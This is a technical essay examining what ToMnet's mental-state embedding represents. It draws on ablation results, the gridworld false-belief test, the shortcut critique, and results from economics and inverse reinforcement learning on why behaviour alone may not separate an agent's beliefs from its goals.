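An embedding that supplies the probabilities $p(z \mid \tau, e_{\text{char}})$ gives the prediction net all the information it needs. A single best guess about the belief or the goal generally leaves out some of that information, because it discards the alternatives.

But a complete copy of the episode is also sufficient, and ToMnet's embedding has room for one. Sufficiency sets only a lower limit on the information in the embedding. The information bottleneck that Rabinowitz and colleagues added in some experiments discourages extra information, which pushes the embedding towards a *minimal* sufficient statistic, one that keeps only what affects the predictions. Such a statistic merges any two mental states that lead to the same predicted behaviour. It would keep the agent's belief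 about the blue object, at least in effect, and drop its belief about a pink object that it will never go near.

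## What the first experiments show about the embedding

Rabinowitz and colleagues measured how much the mental-state embedding improves ToMnet's predictions, but they published no analysis of what it contains. Readers have to infer its contents from how the predictions change when the embedding is missing and when objects move out of an agent's sight.

### Removing and shuffling the embeddings

The removal experiment compared four versions of ToMnet. One had both the character net and the mental-state net, two had only one of them, and the last had neither and predicted from the query state alone. They learned from 120 reinforcement-learning agents (three species, four preferred objects, ten random seeds), and the researchers then tested them on 120 new agents. They also shuffled the embeddings within each batch of samples, so that the prediction net usually received an embedding that belonged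 to a different agent. The average losses on the new agents were as follows, with lower numbers being better:

| Embeddings available | Next action | Objects consumed | Future positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Character only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Mental-state only | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| Both, character shuffled | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |
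| Both, mental-state shuffled | 1.20 | 0.23 | 2.33 |
| Both, both shuffled | 2.02 | 0.77 | 3.31 |

For scale, a network that gave all five actions equal probability would have an action loss of ln 5, or about 1.61. A loss of 1.12 means the network typically gave the agent's actual move a probability of about 33%, and a loss of 0.73 means about 48%.

The consumption losses suggest that stable preferences are encoded mostly in the character embedding. What an agent will consume depends largely on which object it prefers, and $e_{\text{char}}$ alone cuts this loss from 0.36 to 0.16. Adding $e_{\text{mental}}$ lowers it only to 0.14. This improvement of 0.02 is smaller than the gap between the character-only network's losses on training agents (0.19) and new ones (0.16), and the table gives no spread across training runs, so it's hard to know how seriously to take it. On its own, $e_{\text{mental}}$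 lowers the consumption loss by 0.06, presumably because an agent's current episode also gives some clues to its preference. Most of that benefit disappears once the character embedding supplies the same information.

The action losses look different. The mental-state embedding lowers them by 0.14 on its own and by 0.13 on top of the character embedding, so here it contributes something that $e_{\text{char}}$ lacks. If both networks predicted as well as their inputs allowed, the 0.13 would equal

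$$I(a_t;\, e_{\text{mental}} \mid x_t, e_{\text{char}}),$$

the information about the next action that $e_{\text{mental}}$ adds to the query state and the character embedding. This is a quantity of information, and the same quantity could come from a belief, a goal or something much duller.

The embedding may record something as mundane as the agent's direction of travel, which the query state doesn't show. Blind agents tend to carry on until they hit a wall and then turn, so an embedding that held only the last action would help considerably in predicting their moves. Sighted agents without memory choose every move from what is currently in their window, so the rest of the episode is irrelevant to an observer that already has such an agent's policy and the query state. Only the third species, sighted agents with memory, can act on an outdated belief about where an object is. The table averages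 over all three species, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.13 comes from agents that can have false beliefs.

The network with only a mental-state net had an action loss of 0.83 on the agents it was trained on and 0.98 on new ones. For the other three versions, the two losses differed by at most 0.02. One explanation is that, without a character net, the mental-state net learned to recognise individual training agents by how they moved, so its embedding partly encoded the agent's identity.

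*Theory of Machine Networks* found something similar in car engines. Its network took ten seconds of driving from a racing simulator (100 pairs of control inputs and resulting movements) and compressed them into an embedding of the machine's current state. In plots of this embedding, SUVs clustered tightly, and so did the heaviest cars, although a car's mass hardly changes during a drive. The network has no separate character net and builds its longer-term embedding from the short-term ones, so information about stable traits had to pass through the short-term embeddings. Training pushes ToMnet less strongly towards this when it has both nets, but the plots show that an embedding meant for temporary states can also carry permanent traits if they help with prediction.

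Shuffling $e_{\text{mental}}$ raises the action loss from 0.73 to 1.20, which shows that the prediction net uses the embedding. But the test can't show which information in the embedding matters, because shuffling removes all of it at once. It also substitutes a grid computed for a different maze, with walls and objects in other places. This loss is higher than the 1.12 of the network with no embeddings, so some of the increase must come from misleading information, not just missing information.

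### What the plotted embeddings show

Every embedding plot in the paper shows $e_{\text{char}}$. For the planning agents, a two-number embedding was enough to separate agents by preferred object, even when the network had learned to predict only the next action. Rabinowitz and colleagues had difficulty seeing any structure in the eight-number embedding for the reinforcement-learning agents.

This changed when the researchers added the information bottleneck, which penalises the observer for the information in its embeddings. Two of the eight numbers then separated the three species, two more separated the preferred objects, and the remaining four carried no information. The preference numbers stayed at their uninformative default for blind agents, whose behaviour can't show a preference. The plot also revealed that some of the sighted agents without memory explored by keeping to the right-hand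 wall and others to the left-hand wall, a division the researchers hadn't known about.

In a later experiment, on agents with different fields of view, the character embedding again separated agents by preferred object. It also separated blind agents and agents with a 3 × 3 window from the rest, but hardly distinguished agents with 7 × 7 and 9 × 9 windows. The researchers suggest that past behaviour does little to tell those two groups apart, or that doing so brings little benefit.

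The researchers also applied the bottleneck to $e_{\text{mental}}$, but they published no plot or other analysis of the result. The character embedding had looked structureless until they compressed it, so the compressed $e_{\text{mental}}$ might have been interpretable too, though not from a scatter plot alone.

A rough calculation suggests that the bottleneck was too weak to force out everything except beliefs. At the final setting, $\beta = 0.01$, each nat of information (about 1.44 bits) adds about 0.01 to the observer's loss. An exact record of where all four objects are takes $4 \ln 121 \approx 19$ nats, which adds about 0.19. In the removal experiment, which had no bottleneck, adding $e_{\text{mental}}$ to $e_{\text{char}}$ lowered the three losses by 0.32 in total. Encoding a complete map of the objects would therefore have lowered the overall loss if the map had provided most of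 that reduction.

### The gridworld Sally-Anne test

In the Sally-Anne test, a child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. The basic ToMnet has no output for an agent's beliefs, so Rabinowitz and colleagues borrowed a method from research on infants and apes and examined the model's predictions of the agent's behavior.

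They trained a ToMnet on 40 sighted agents with memory and a 5 × 5 window, then tested it on 40 new ones. In a hand-built scenario, an agent that prefers blue sees the blue object and has to walk away from it to reach the subgoal. The researchers forced the agents along this route. When an agent arrived at the subgoal, the other objects either swapped places or stayed put, and the length of the route determined whether the blue object's old square was still in the agent's window. The researchers then measured how much a swap reduced the probability of turning back to the left:

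$$\Delta\pi_L = \frac{\pi(\text{left} \mid \text{no swap}) - \pi(\text{left} \mid \text{swap})}{\pi(\text{left} \mid \text{no swap})}.$$

A swap made the agent far less likely to turn back if the old square was within two squares of the agent, but made no difference if it was further away. ToMnet's predictions followed the same pattern, even though its query state showed every swap.

A second version used ordinary test mazes. The researchers let agents run until they reached the subgoal, kept only the episodes in which the agent had seen its preferred object on the way, and compared what happened with and without a swap at that point. They measured the change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

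$$D_{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q),$$

which is zero when the two distributions $p$ and $q$ are the same. Here $p$ and $q$ are the next-move probabilities with and without the swap. The agents' next moves changed when the swap happened within two squares and not otherwise. ToMnet predicted large changes for nearby swaps and small ones for distant swaps, but its boundary was soft. It gave too much weight to changes just beyond the agent's view.

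ToMnet's predictions about later behavior were also qualitatively right. The agents had learned that objects sometimes swap, so an agent that walked back to an empty square would start to search. A distant swap therefore changed where the agent spent the rest of the episode even when it didn't change the agent's next move, and ToMnet's maps of future positions changed accordingly.

The patterns were clearer when a ToMnet learned from agents with several sizes of window, which it had to infer from their past behaviour. It expected agents with a 9 × 9 window to react to swaps at distances where agents with a 3 × 3 window would not. It also learned that agents with a 3 × 3 window reacted more sharply to a swap right beside them than those with larger windows. Rabinowitz and colleagues speculate that an agent with a large window can afford to react a step late, while one with a small window may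 lose sight of the object after one wrong step. An agent's next move therefore doesn't always show what it has noticed. In one of the paper's examples, the preferred blue object appears directly above an agent with a 5 × 5 window, and the agent barely changes its next move but almost always returns to the object shortly afterwards.

The researchers were most surprised by the results from a ToMnet trained on episodes without swaps. Its training data included no examples of an agent heading for an object that was no longer there, yet its predictions on the swap test had qualitatively the same pattern.

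### How a stored map or a distance rule could pass

The timing of the test limits what it can show about $e_{\text{mental}}$. The two conditions share the same history until the swap, and the mental-state net takes only that history as input. The paper's description implies that the observer's query is the state at the moment of the swap. If so, the swap appears only in the query state, and $e_{\text{mental}}$ is the same whether or not the objects moved and whether or not the agent could see them move. The difference between ToMnet's two predictions then arises entirely in the prediction net.

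So the embedding could simply store the layout of the maze as it was one step earlier. Call this stored map $m$, and let $d_s$ be the distance from the agent to square $s$. The prediction net could then build a composite layout,

$$L(s) = w(d_s)\, x_t(s) + \big(1 - w(d_s)\big)\, m(s),$$

and predict that the agent will walk to its preferred object in $L$. The weight $w$ is close to 1 near the agent, where the current layout counts, and close to 0 further away, where the old one does. If $w$ falls off gradually, this produces the soft boundary. If the prediction net takes the range of $w$ from the character embedding, it also produces the difference between agents with small and large windows. Nothing in $m$ concerns the agent. It would be the same map if the agent had spent the whole episode with its eyes shut.

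Such a map, like an old photograph, can be out of date without anyone believing anything. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) reports that in the human brain, the right temporoparietal junction responds substantially more to false beliefs than to the same content in false photographs, maps or signs, although some studies dispute this. The paper concludes that language models succeed on false-belief tasks by combining reusable parts, including a general mechanism for detecting divergence. ToMnet has a different architecture and training, so this conclusion applies to it only by analogy, but comparing an old layout with a new one would be a similar general-purpose operation.

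The stored map should fail for an object that the agent has never seen. The composite layout would include the object at its old position, and the prediction net would predict that the agent walks straight to it. But the second test used only mazes from episodes in which the agent had seen its preferred object, so it could not reveal this failure.

A network could match much of the pattern with even less. The divergence curves compare ToMnet's predictions with and without a swap, and don't measure whether either is correct. Suppose a network used only nearby objects to predict the next move, but also used distant ones to predict what happens later in the episode. A distant swap would change its map of future positions but not its next-move prediction, matching the curves, even if the network had no memory of where the blue object used to be. The hand-built scenario has the same limitation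 because $\Delta\pi_L$ is a relative change. It would be zero for a distant swap whether the network had given "left" a probability of 90% or 10%. An obvious check is to run the swap test on a ToMnet with no mental-state net, but Rabinowitz and colleagues don't report doing this.

ToMnet's memory may do more than this. An agent with a limited view can't head for an object it hasn't found, so an observer that tracks which objects the agent has passed will predict better. This information can only reach the prediction net through $e_{\text{mental}}$, so training favours an embedding that holds at least the agent's path, and perhaps a list of the objects that came within view.

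The training without swaps makes it unlikely that the network had memorised how agents react to swaps, but it does much less to decide between a stored map and a belief. In episodes without swaps, the old and current layouts match for every object still in the maze, so the prediction net could take a distant object's position from either one equally well. If ToMnet did rely on the old position when a swap made the two differ, this was because of how the network happened to generalise, since no training example had favoured the old position over the current one.

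### The added belief output

For objects that an agent isn't about to approach, behaviour reveals little about what the agent believes. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore gave ToMnet another output, which reports the agent's beliefs directly. For each of the five objects it produces a predicted distribution $\hat b_k$ over the object's possible positions, and training adds the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{belief}} = -\sum_k \sum_s b_k(s) \log \hat b_k(s).$$

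The labels $b_k$ came from the observed agents, which had learned during training to output both a policy and their best estimate of where every object was. ToMnet did not receive these estimates at test time and had to predict them from the agents' movements.

ToMnet predicted the agents' beliefs fairly well. Its predictions changed after a swap that the agent could see and stayed mostly the same after one that it couldn't. It also learned that agents with a 9 × 9 window update their beliefs over a longer range, though the boundary in its predictions was again soft. The pattern held when the training data contained no swaps. This is the paper's best evidence that ToMnet as a whole can supply information about beliefs, including beliefs that don't affect the agent's next move.

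The labels measure the states that drive behaviour only indirectly. An agent's belief output and its policy read from the same memory, but the output has no influence on the policy. The agents learned to produce the output by comparing their estimates with the true layout. So an agent's memory could in principle hold different information for the belief output and the policy.

A more serious limit is that the new output reads the shared layers of the prediction net, which combine $e_{\text{mental}}$ with the character embedding and the query state. Most of the time an agent that has seen an object is right about where it is, so the query state already gives the answer. In the swap test, the embedding is the same in both conditions, so the prediction net must work out whether the belief has changed. The stored map would be enough for this task, because the composite layout $L$ is close to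 what an agent believes about the objects it has seen, and the belief output could read it directly. Success on this task therefore doesn't show that beliefs are in $e_{\text{mental}}$. The removal experiment also didn't cover the belief loss, so there is no figure for how much worse the reported beliefs would be without the embedding.

The new loss also changes what it is supposed to measure, because it trains the mental-state net to keep any content that helps predict the labels. Finding beliefs in this network's embedding would not show whether they were also in that of the original ToMnet, which learned only from behaviour.

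Bianco and colleagues compared versions of their observer network with and without a belief output. The version with beliefs had both the highest accuracy at predicting behaviour, 72.43% after training on 300 maps, and the lowest, 59.26% after training on only 5. Its advantage was largest at intermediate amounts of data and shrank as the data grew, which the researchers interpret as a regularising effect that becomes redundant with many examples. Given enough behavioural data, a network evidently learns most of what belief labels would have taught it about predicting actions. It could do this by inferring the beliefs or by finding other features that predict actions equally well.

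### The shortcut objection

Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that results like ToMnet's have a simpler explanation. Deep networks often learn *shortcuts*, simple decision rules that score well on a task without the process the researchers intended. For example, an image classifier may recognise an animal by the background. They say that training for theory of mind is especially prone to this because no task unequivocally requires theory of mind. Researchers pick tasks that people would solve by thinking about minds, but the network is trained only to score well. For the false-belief simulation in *Machine Theory of Mind*, they suggest that a combination of features "such as positions and distances between elements" could be enough.

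Their worked example comes from a paper that several of them wrote. In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to play the subordinate in a gridworld version of the chimpanzee experiment. The agent earned 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant couldn't see and lost 1,000 for eating food that the dominant could see. The dominant's position and orientation and the food's position determine the right answer, and a network can combine these geometrically without representing what any agent sees.

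Aru and colleagues call these *potential* shortcuts and don't claim that any of the networks used them. Two sets of experiments from 2021 show networks of this family taking shortcuts, though on tasks about goals. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, objected that ToMnet's training and test episodes came from the same distribution, which makes it hard to tell how abstract its knowledge is. They tested three networks inspired by ToMnet on scenes adapted from infant research. In one task, an agent chooses the same one of two objects eight times, and the network is then shown the agent going either to that object in a new place or to the other object in the old place. Two of the networks performed at chance. In about 70% of trials, they predicted that the agent would go to the closer object, whatever it had chosen before. The third rated the correct outcome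 as less surprising in only 26.3% of pairs of outcomes, because it had learned the agent's usual destination rather than which object the agent preferred.

During training, these networks had passed a version of the preference task in which both objects were right next to the agent, so they failed only when the situation changed. *AGENT* (2021) reports a similar result for an extended ToMnet, which did reasonably well on configurations like those it had trained on and poorly on different physical situations. Neither result is about false beliefs. The networks that Gandhi and colleagues tested summarised an agent's earlier trials, so their embedding corresponds to $e_{\text{char}}$, not $e_{\text{mental}}$.

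Nguyen and colleagues, who built ToMMY, regard the gridworld false-belief test as simple and made a harder one. Theirs has three rooms that are lit only while the agent is inside. The agent starts among some keys, passes through a room of distracting balls, and finds a box whose colour shows which key it needs. The keys may swap places while it is away. When it returns, the observer can see where the keys are now, but has to remember where they were at the start and what colour the box was. ToMMY predicted the agent's path more accurately than ToMnet did. Its attention weights were highest on the moments in the key room and the box room, so it retrieved the right events. But these events supply an old layout and a goal, and a network could predict the path by combining them, without a separate representation of what the agent believes.

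The best reply to the shortcut objection is that a rule about distances is the correct theory of what an agent in ToMnet's world can see. Each agent sees whatever falls inside a square window around it, so an agent with a 5 × 5 window can see exactly those squares that are within two squares of it. It would be odd to count such a rule against the network. Nor would one fixed rule be enough, since ToMnet adjusts the range to each agent after watching it in four earlier episodes, and its predictions carry over to swaps even when it has never seen one. Rabinowitz and colleagues take from Dennett the standard that understanding others means predicting them well, and by that standard a network that does all this has learned something about false beliefs. Aru and colleagues themselves grant that adults rely on shortcuts when their attention is elsewhere, and that shortcuts are a valid way for people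 and other animals to solve such tasks.

This reply counts against the suggestion that ToMnet learned nothing about seeing and believing, but it is a weaker defence of the name "mental-state embedding". The whole network could produce everything the reply mentions, with $e_{\text{char}}$ supplying the size of the window, $e_{\text{mental}}$ supplying an old map and the prediction net combining the two. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes how research on language models moved from "passes the Sally-Anne task" to "can attribute false belief" to "has Theory of Mind", in the sense of a specific computation. Reading ToMnet's result as a finding about $e_{\text{mental}}$ goes further, because it also assumes where in the network the computation happens. Aru and colleagues recommend investigating the location directly, by testing what a network's internal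 layers encode and then removing the relevant parts to see whether it can still do the task.

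## Why behaviour alone may not separate beliefs from goals

An observer trained only on agents' behaviour may not learn to distinguish their beliefs from their goals. Agents with different beliefs and goals can behave identically, so the observer would predict their behaviour just as well if it treated them as the same agent.

The first premise holds for the basic ToMnet. But "behaviour" here includes the layout around every choice, several past episodes of the same agent and, during training, millions of episodes from other agents. Whether different mental states can produce the same behaviour depends on how much of this the observer sees.

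### Two agents that make the same choices

Suppose an agent has to choose between two cafés. It thinks café A is open with probability $p$. Going there is worth $u$ to the agent if A is open and nothing if A is closed. Café B is certainly open and worth $b$. The agent goes to A when

$$p \times u > b.$$

Going to A has an expected value of 1.8 both for an agent with $p = 0.9$ and $u = 2$ and for one with $p = 0.6$ and $u = 3$, so the two agents make the same choice whatever $b$ is. An observer who saw a thousand choices with different values of $b$ could estimate the 1.8 very precisely but still couldn't tell which belief and preference produced it. The choice does reveal the current goal, such as going to A, but that goal depends on both belief and preference.

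If both agents see that A is open, A is worth 2 to the first and 3 to the second. When B is worth 2.5, the first agent goes to B and the second goes to A.

Economists have known a general form of this problem for decades. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, considers an agent that assigns probability $\mu(s)$ to each state of the world $s$ and values outcomes with a utility function $u_s$, which may differ between states. For any other belief $\tilde\mu$ that gives every state some probability, one can rescale the utilities to

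$$\tilde u_s = \frac{\mu(s)}{\tilde\mu(s)}\, u_s.$$

If an agent's probabilities change but its utilities change to keep the product of the two the same in every state, the agent makes the same choices. In Tsakas's example, a man is paralysed and may or may not recover. His wife is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovery. If money is worth twice as much to her when he recovers, because he can enjoy it with her, the same indifference implies a chance of about 82%.

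This rescaling makes the café problem harder. When A is open, everything, including café B, is worth 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as much to the second agent as to the first. When A is closed, everything is worth 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 times as much. After both agents see that A is open, the second values A at 3 and B at 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75, so it goes to B, as the first agent does. Their choices after seeing that A is open therefore distinguish them only if we assume that B's value doesn't depend on whether A is open.

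That is a reasonable assumption about cafés, and it is true by construction in ToMnet's mazes, where an agent's preferred object is worth 1 regardless of where the other objects are. The observer isn't given this fact but can learn it, because every reinforcement-learning agent in its training population fits it. Tsakas looks for situations in which a weaker assumption is enough. The wife has a stake in her husband's recovery, but once he has recovered, she presumably doesn't care whether he took an experimental drug or a placebo. Her bets about the drug can then reveal her beliefs about it, and Tsakas proves that those beliefs are enough to work out her belief about his recovery.

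### What the formal results assume

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its actions. Most work on it assumes that the agent has correct beliefs about how the world works. Even then, the agent's policy in one environment doesn't determine its reward function.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly what remains undetermined. Their agent chooses better actions more often but gives every action some probability, and a number $\lambda$ controls how random it is. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be its policy, $\gamma$ the factor by which it discounts future rewards and $T(s' \mid s, a)$ the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to $s'$. Choose any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. The reward function

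$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s')$$

then makes exactly this policy optimal, and $v(s)$ is how much the agent can expect to gain from state $s$ onwards. With 10 states and 5 actions there are 50 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 40 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. The missing 10 are the values of $v$.

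The simplest choice is $v = 0$, which makes the reward $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The agent then has no destination and just likes the moves it usually makes. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such a reward fits the observed behaviour perfectly but can give wrong predictions in a new environment. If someone blocked the corridor to the blue object, an agent that wanted the object would take a detour, while an agent that liked turning left at that square would still turn left into the blockage.

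Changing the environment can therefore resolve the ambiguity about rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward can be recovered up to a constant from two policies with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities, provided these differ enough. Subtracting the formula for one policy from the formula for the other cancels the reward and leaves linear equations for the two unknown value functions (50 equations in 20 unknowns in the example above). The discount factors or transition probabilities differ enough if these equations determine at least one of the value functions up to a constant. ToMnet's training mazes have random walls and object positions, so this kind of ambiguity should be a minor problem for it.

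However, the theorem requires the researcher to know $T$ and the agent to plan with the same $T$. An agent with a false belief about the blue object's location plans with a different $T$. So Cao and colleagues separate an agent's immediate rewards from its expectations of future reward, but not what it wants from what it believes.

Rawat and Rust, who survey these methods in economics and machine learning, also cover the joint problem, in which the discount factor, the rewards and the agent's beliefs about transitions are all unknown. With 10 states and 5 actions, more than 500 unknowns must be inferred from the same 40 numbers. Economists often make the problem manageable by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities, but this rules out false beliefs. They can instead study people whose rewards are known. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson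 and colleagues on professional tennis servers, who presumably want to win the game. Given that goal and some restrictions on the form of the servers' beliefs, researchers can infer from the direction of the serves how the servers think each serve affects their chances.

ToMnet's position is more like that of the tennis researchers. It can use four past episodes to infer which object an agent prefers. Preferences don't change in this population, so if the agent then walks away from that object, ToMnet can attribute this to what the agent has seen. This is the strongest objection to applying the general argument to ToMnet.

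Knowing an agent's goal doesn't always reveal its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an agent whose goal is known and whose beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the training environment, where people have observed it. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure. Two possible internal models agree on every probability in the training environment but differ once a second drug fixes the patient's blood pressure at one level. Under the first model, treatment 1 then succeeds in 80% of cases and treatment 0 in 20%. Under the second, treatment 1 succeeds in 40% and treatment 0 in 80%. Because the AI's earlier behaviour is consistent with both models, it doesn't show which treatment the AI will choose.

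They also derive the condition for ruling a choice out. If the agent has no other information about the patient, and the outcome is either success ($Y = 1$) or failure ($Y = 0$), an observer can be sure that the agent won't choose treatment $d^*$ when blood pressure is fixed at $z$ only if some other treatment $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) + P_{d^*}(Z = z, Y = 0) > 1.$$

These are probabilities in the training environment, where $Z$ is the blood pressure. The sum can exceed one only if the level $z$ was already common there. In the example, the sum is 0.6 for one pair of treatments and 0.2 for the other, so neither treatment can be ruled out. Training episodes without swap events leave a similar gap for an observer.

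### When the agent may plan badly

All of these results assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants, apart from some random noise. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes an agent as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The planner covers everything that affects how the agent acts on its reward function, including biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs.

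If we assume nothing about how an agent plans, any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that policy. An agent that reliably walks to the blue object might want it and plan well, want nothing and follow a fixed habit, or hate the object and plan as badly as possible. The last explanation fits because reversing both the reward and the planner gives back the original policy. Observing the agent in more mazes needn't help, because the reversed pair behaves like the original in all of them.

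Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The reversed pair needs a program at most slightly longer than the original's, and some of the empty explanations, such as the fixed habit, are about as short as any explanation can be. The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language and they have to assume a "reasonable" one. They conclude that inferring preferences requires assumptions about how rational the agent is, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone.

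This result matters more for interpreting a network than for predicting behaviour with it. The reversed pair gives the same predictions as the original in every situation, so an observer could not gain by distinguishing them and could use the same embedding for both. The person interpreting the embedding chooses whether to label a pattern in it "wants blue" or "avoids blue, incompetently", and nearly everyone would choose the first. The two café agents, however, eventually behave differently, at least if their utilities don't depend on the state. An observer that merges them will make mistakes once the agents have seen that A is open.

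### Inferring beliefs and desires together

If researchers do assume rationality, they can try to infer beliefs and rewards together. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, did this for a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each box, and the box's colour is an unreliable cue to whether food is there. The agent understands the task but has some of the probabilities wrong. In the first box, food appears with probability 0.15 per step and disappears with probability 0.05, but the agent assumes 0.2 and 0.1. The agent gets a reward of 1 for food and loses 0.3 for opening a box and 0.2 for each move between locations.

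Wu and colleagues model the agent as planning in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent keeps a probability that each box contains food, updates it after every cue and usually takes the action with the highest expected reward. To invert this process, the method alternates between estimating what the agent believed at each moment, given the current guesses about its assumptions and costs, and adjusting those guesses to make the observed actions more probable. Wu and colleagues report that this recovered both the agent's mistaken assumptions and its rewards.

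The passage of time probably makes it easier to separate beliefs from goals. An agent that has just opened a box knows it is empty, and its belief that food has returned then grows at a rate that depends on its assumptions. After one step without any cue, this agent would put the probability at 20%, when it is really 15%. The costs don't change like this over time, so the timing of the agent's return visits is evidence about its beliefs.

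It also helps the method that the researcher knows the structure of the task and receives every cue the agent receives, and that a simulated agent plans the way the method assumes. The fitting procedure may stop at a solution that is only locally best. Recovering the right answer in simulation shows that the approach can work, but it does not prove that no other combination of beliefs and rewards would fit equally well.

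The best-known reply to the general argument comes from *Bayesian theory of mind*, which models people as inferring each other's beliefs and desires from behaviour. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed participants animations of a hungry student on a campus with three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) but only two parking spots. A building hides the far spot from the student at first. In the main example, the student sees the Korean truck in the near spot but walks past it and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck, which never appears in the animation.

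The corner of the building plays the same role as learning that café A is open. Before the student reaches it, he chooses under uncertainty, and afterwards he knows what is there. Turning back shows that he prefers Korean food to Lebanese, so he can't have gone around the building in the hope of Lebanese food. The walk made sense only if, roughly,

$$p_M\,(u_M - u_K) > c,$$

where $p_M$ is the probability he gave to the Mexican truck being there, $u_M$ and $u_K$ are the values of the two meals and $c$ is the cost of the extra walking. So he must like Mexican food better than Korean and think there is some chance of getting it. But this is a product again. A confident student with a mild preference and a doubtful one with a strong preference could take exactly the same path.

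Baker and colleagues' model deals with what is left by starting from roughly uniform prior probabilities over beliefs and desires. For a single step it computes

$$\Pr(B, D, P, S \mid A) \propto \Pr(A \mid B_1, D)\,\Pr(B_1 \mid P, B_0)\,\Pr(P \mid S)\,\Pr(B_0, D, S).$$

Here $S$ is the situation, $P$ is what the agent perceives, $B_0$ and $B_1$ are its beliefs before and after perceiving it (together $B$), $D$ is its desires and $A$ is its action. The factor $\Pr(P \mid S)$ contains the rule that the agent perceives whatever is in its line of sight. This rule limits which beliefs the model can use to explain an action, so it can't explain every odd move by assigning the agent whatever false belief would fit.

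Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs, and Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with the full model and three alternatives across 73 scenarios:

| Model | Correlation with desire ratings | Correlation with belief ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
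| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Removing uncertain beliefs from the model also made its desire predictions worse, which supports the idea that people infer beliefs and desires together. When Baker and colleagues averaged the scenarios within seven basic types, the full model's correlations rose to 0.97 and 0.91. However, the motion-cue model, which mapped features such as movement towards a truck straight onto the ratings, matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model did, and this complicates the account. Baker and colleagues reply that the motion-cue model's predictions were poorly calibrated, falling mostly into two clusters.

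These correlations measure agreement with human judgements. The animated student had no actual beliefs, so the experiment can't measure how accurately people or the model recover an agent's real mental state. Baker and colleagues also left out five other scenarios because no rational agent would have behaved as the student did in them. Some paths remained ambiguous even with the rationality assumption. When the student looked round the building, found the far spot empty and went back, neither the participants nor the model could tell whether he had hoped for Lebanese or Mexican food.

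Still, the experiment is good evidence that behaviour can sometimes separate beliefs from desires. An observer that knows what an agent could see, and assumes the agent is reasonably efficient, can learn something about both from one short walk. Baker and colleagues built that knowledge and assumption into their model. ToMnet has to learn them from the agents it trains on, so the choice of agents matters a great deal.

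### What a training population has to vary

Suppose an agent in ToMnet's maze has seen the blue object on the left and the green object on the right, and a swap event then exchanges them. Which way it goes depends on what it wants and on whether the swap happened in view:

| | Swap out of view | Swap in view |
|---|---|---|
| Agent wants blue | Left | Right |
| Agent wants green | Right | Left |

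If all four cases are equally common, an observer can't tell from an agent going left what it prefers or whether it saw the swap. An observer that already knows one of these can work out the other from the move. But if every agent that wanted blue missed the swap and every agent that wanted green saw it, they would all go left, and the observer could predict every move without any information about preferences or beliefs.

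Training therefore has to include agents with the same preference and different beliefs, agents with the same beliefs and different preferences, and preferably every combination. ToMnet's population partly meets this requirement. Preferences differ between agents, while the random mazes, the swaps and (in the later experiments) the different window sizes vary what agents have seen. But what an agent knows still depends partly on its preference, because agents look for what they want. An agent that prefers blue explores until it finds the blue object, which affects how much it learns about the rest of the maze. Researchers can weaken this link by forcing agents along fixed routes, as Rabinowitz and colleagues did in their hand-built swap scenario.

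An agent that walks past the blue object may not want it, may not have noticed it or may be a poor planner. If agents differ in planning ability, the analysis has to account for that too.

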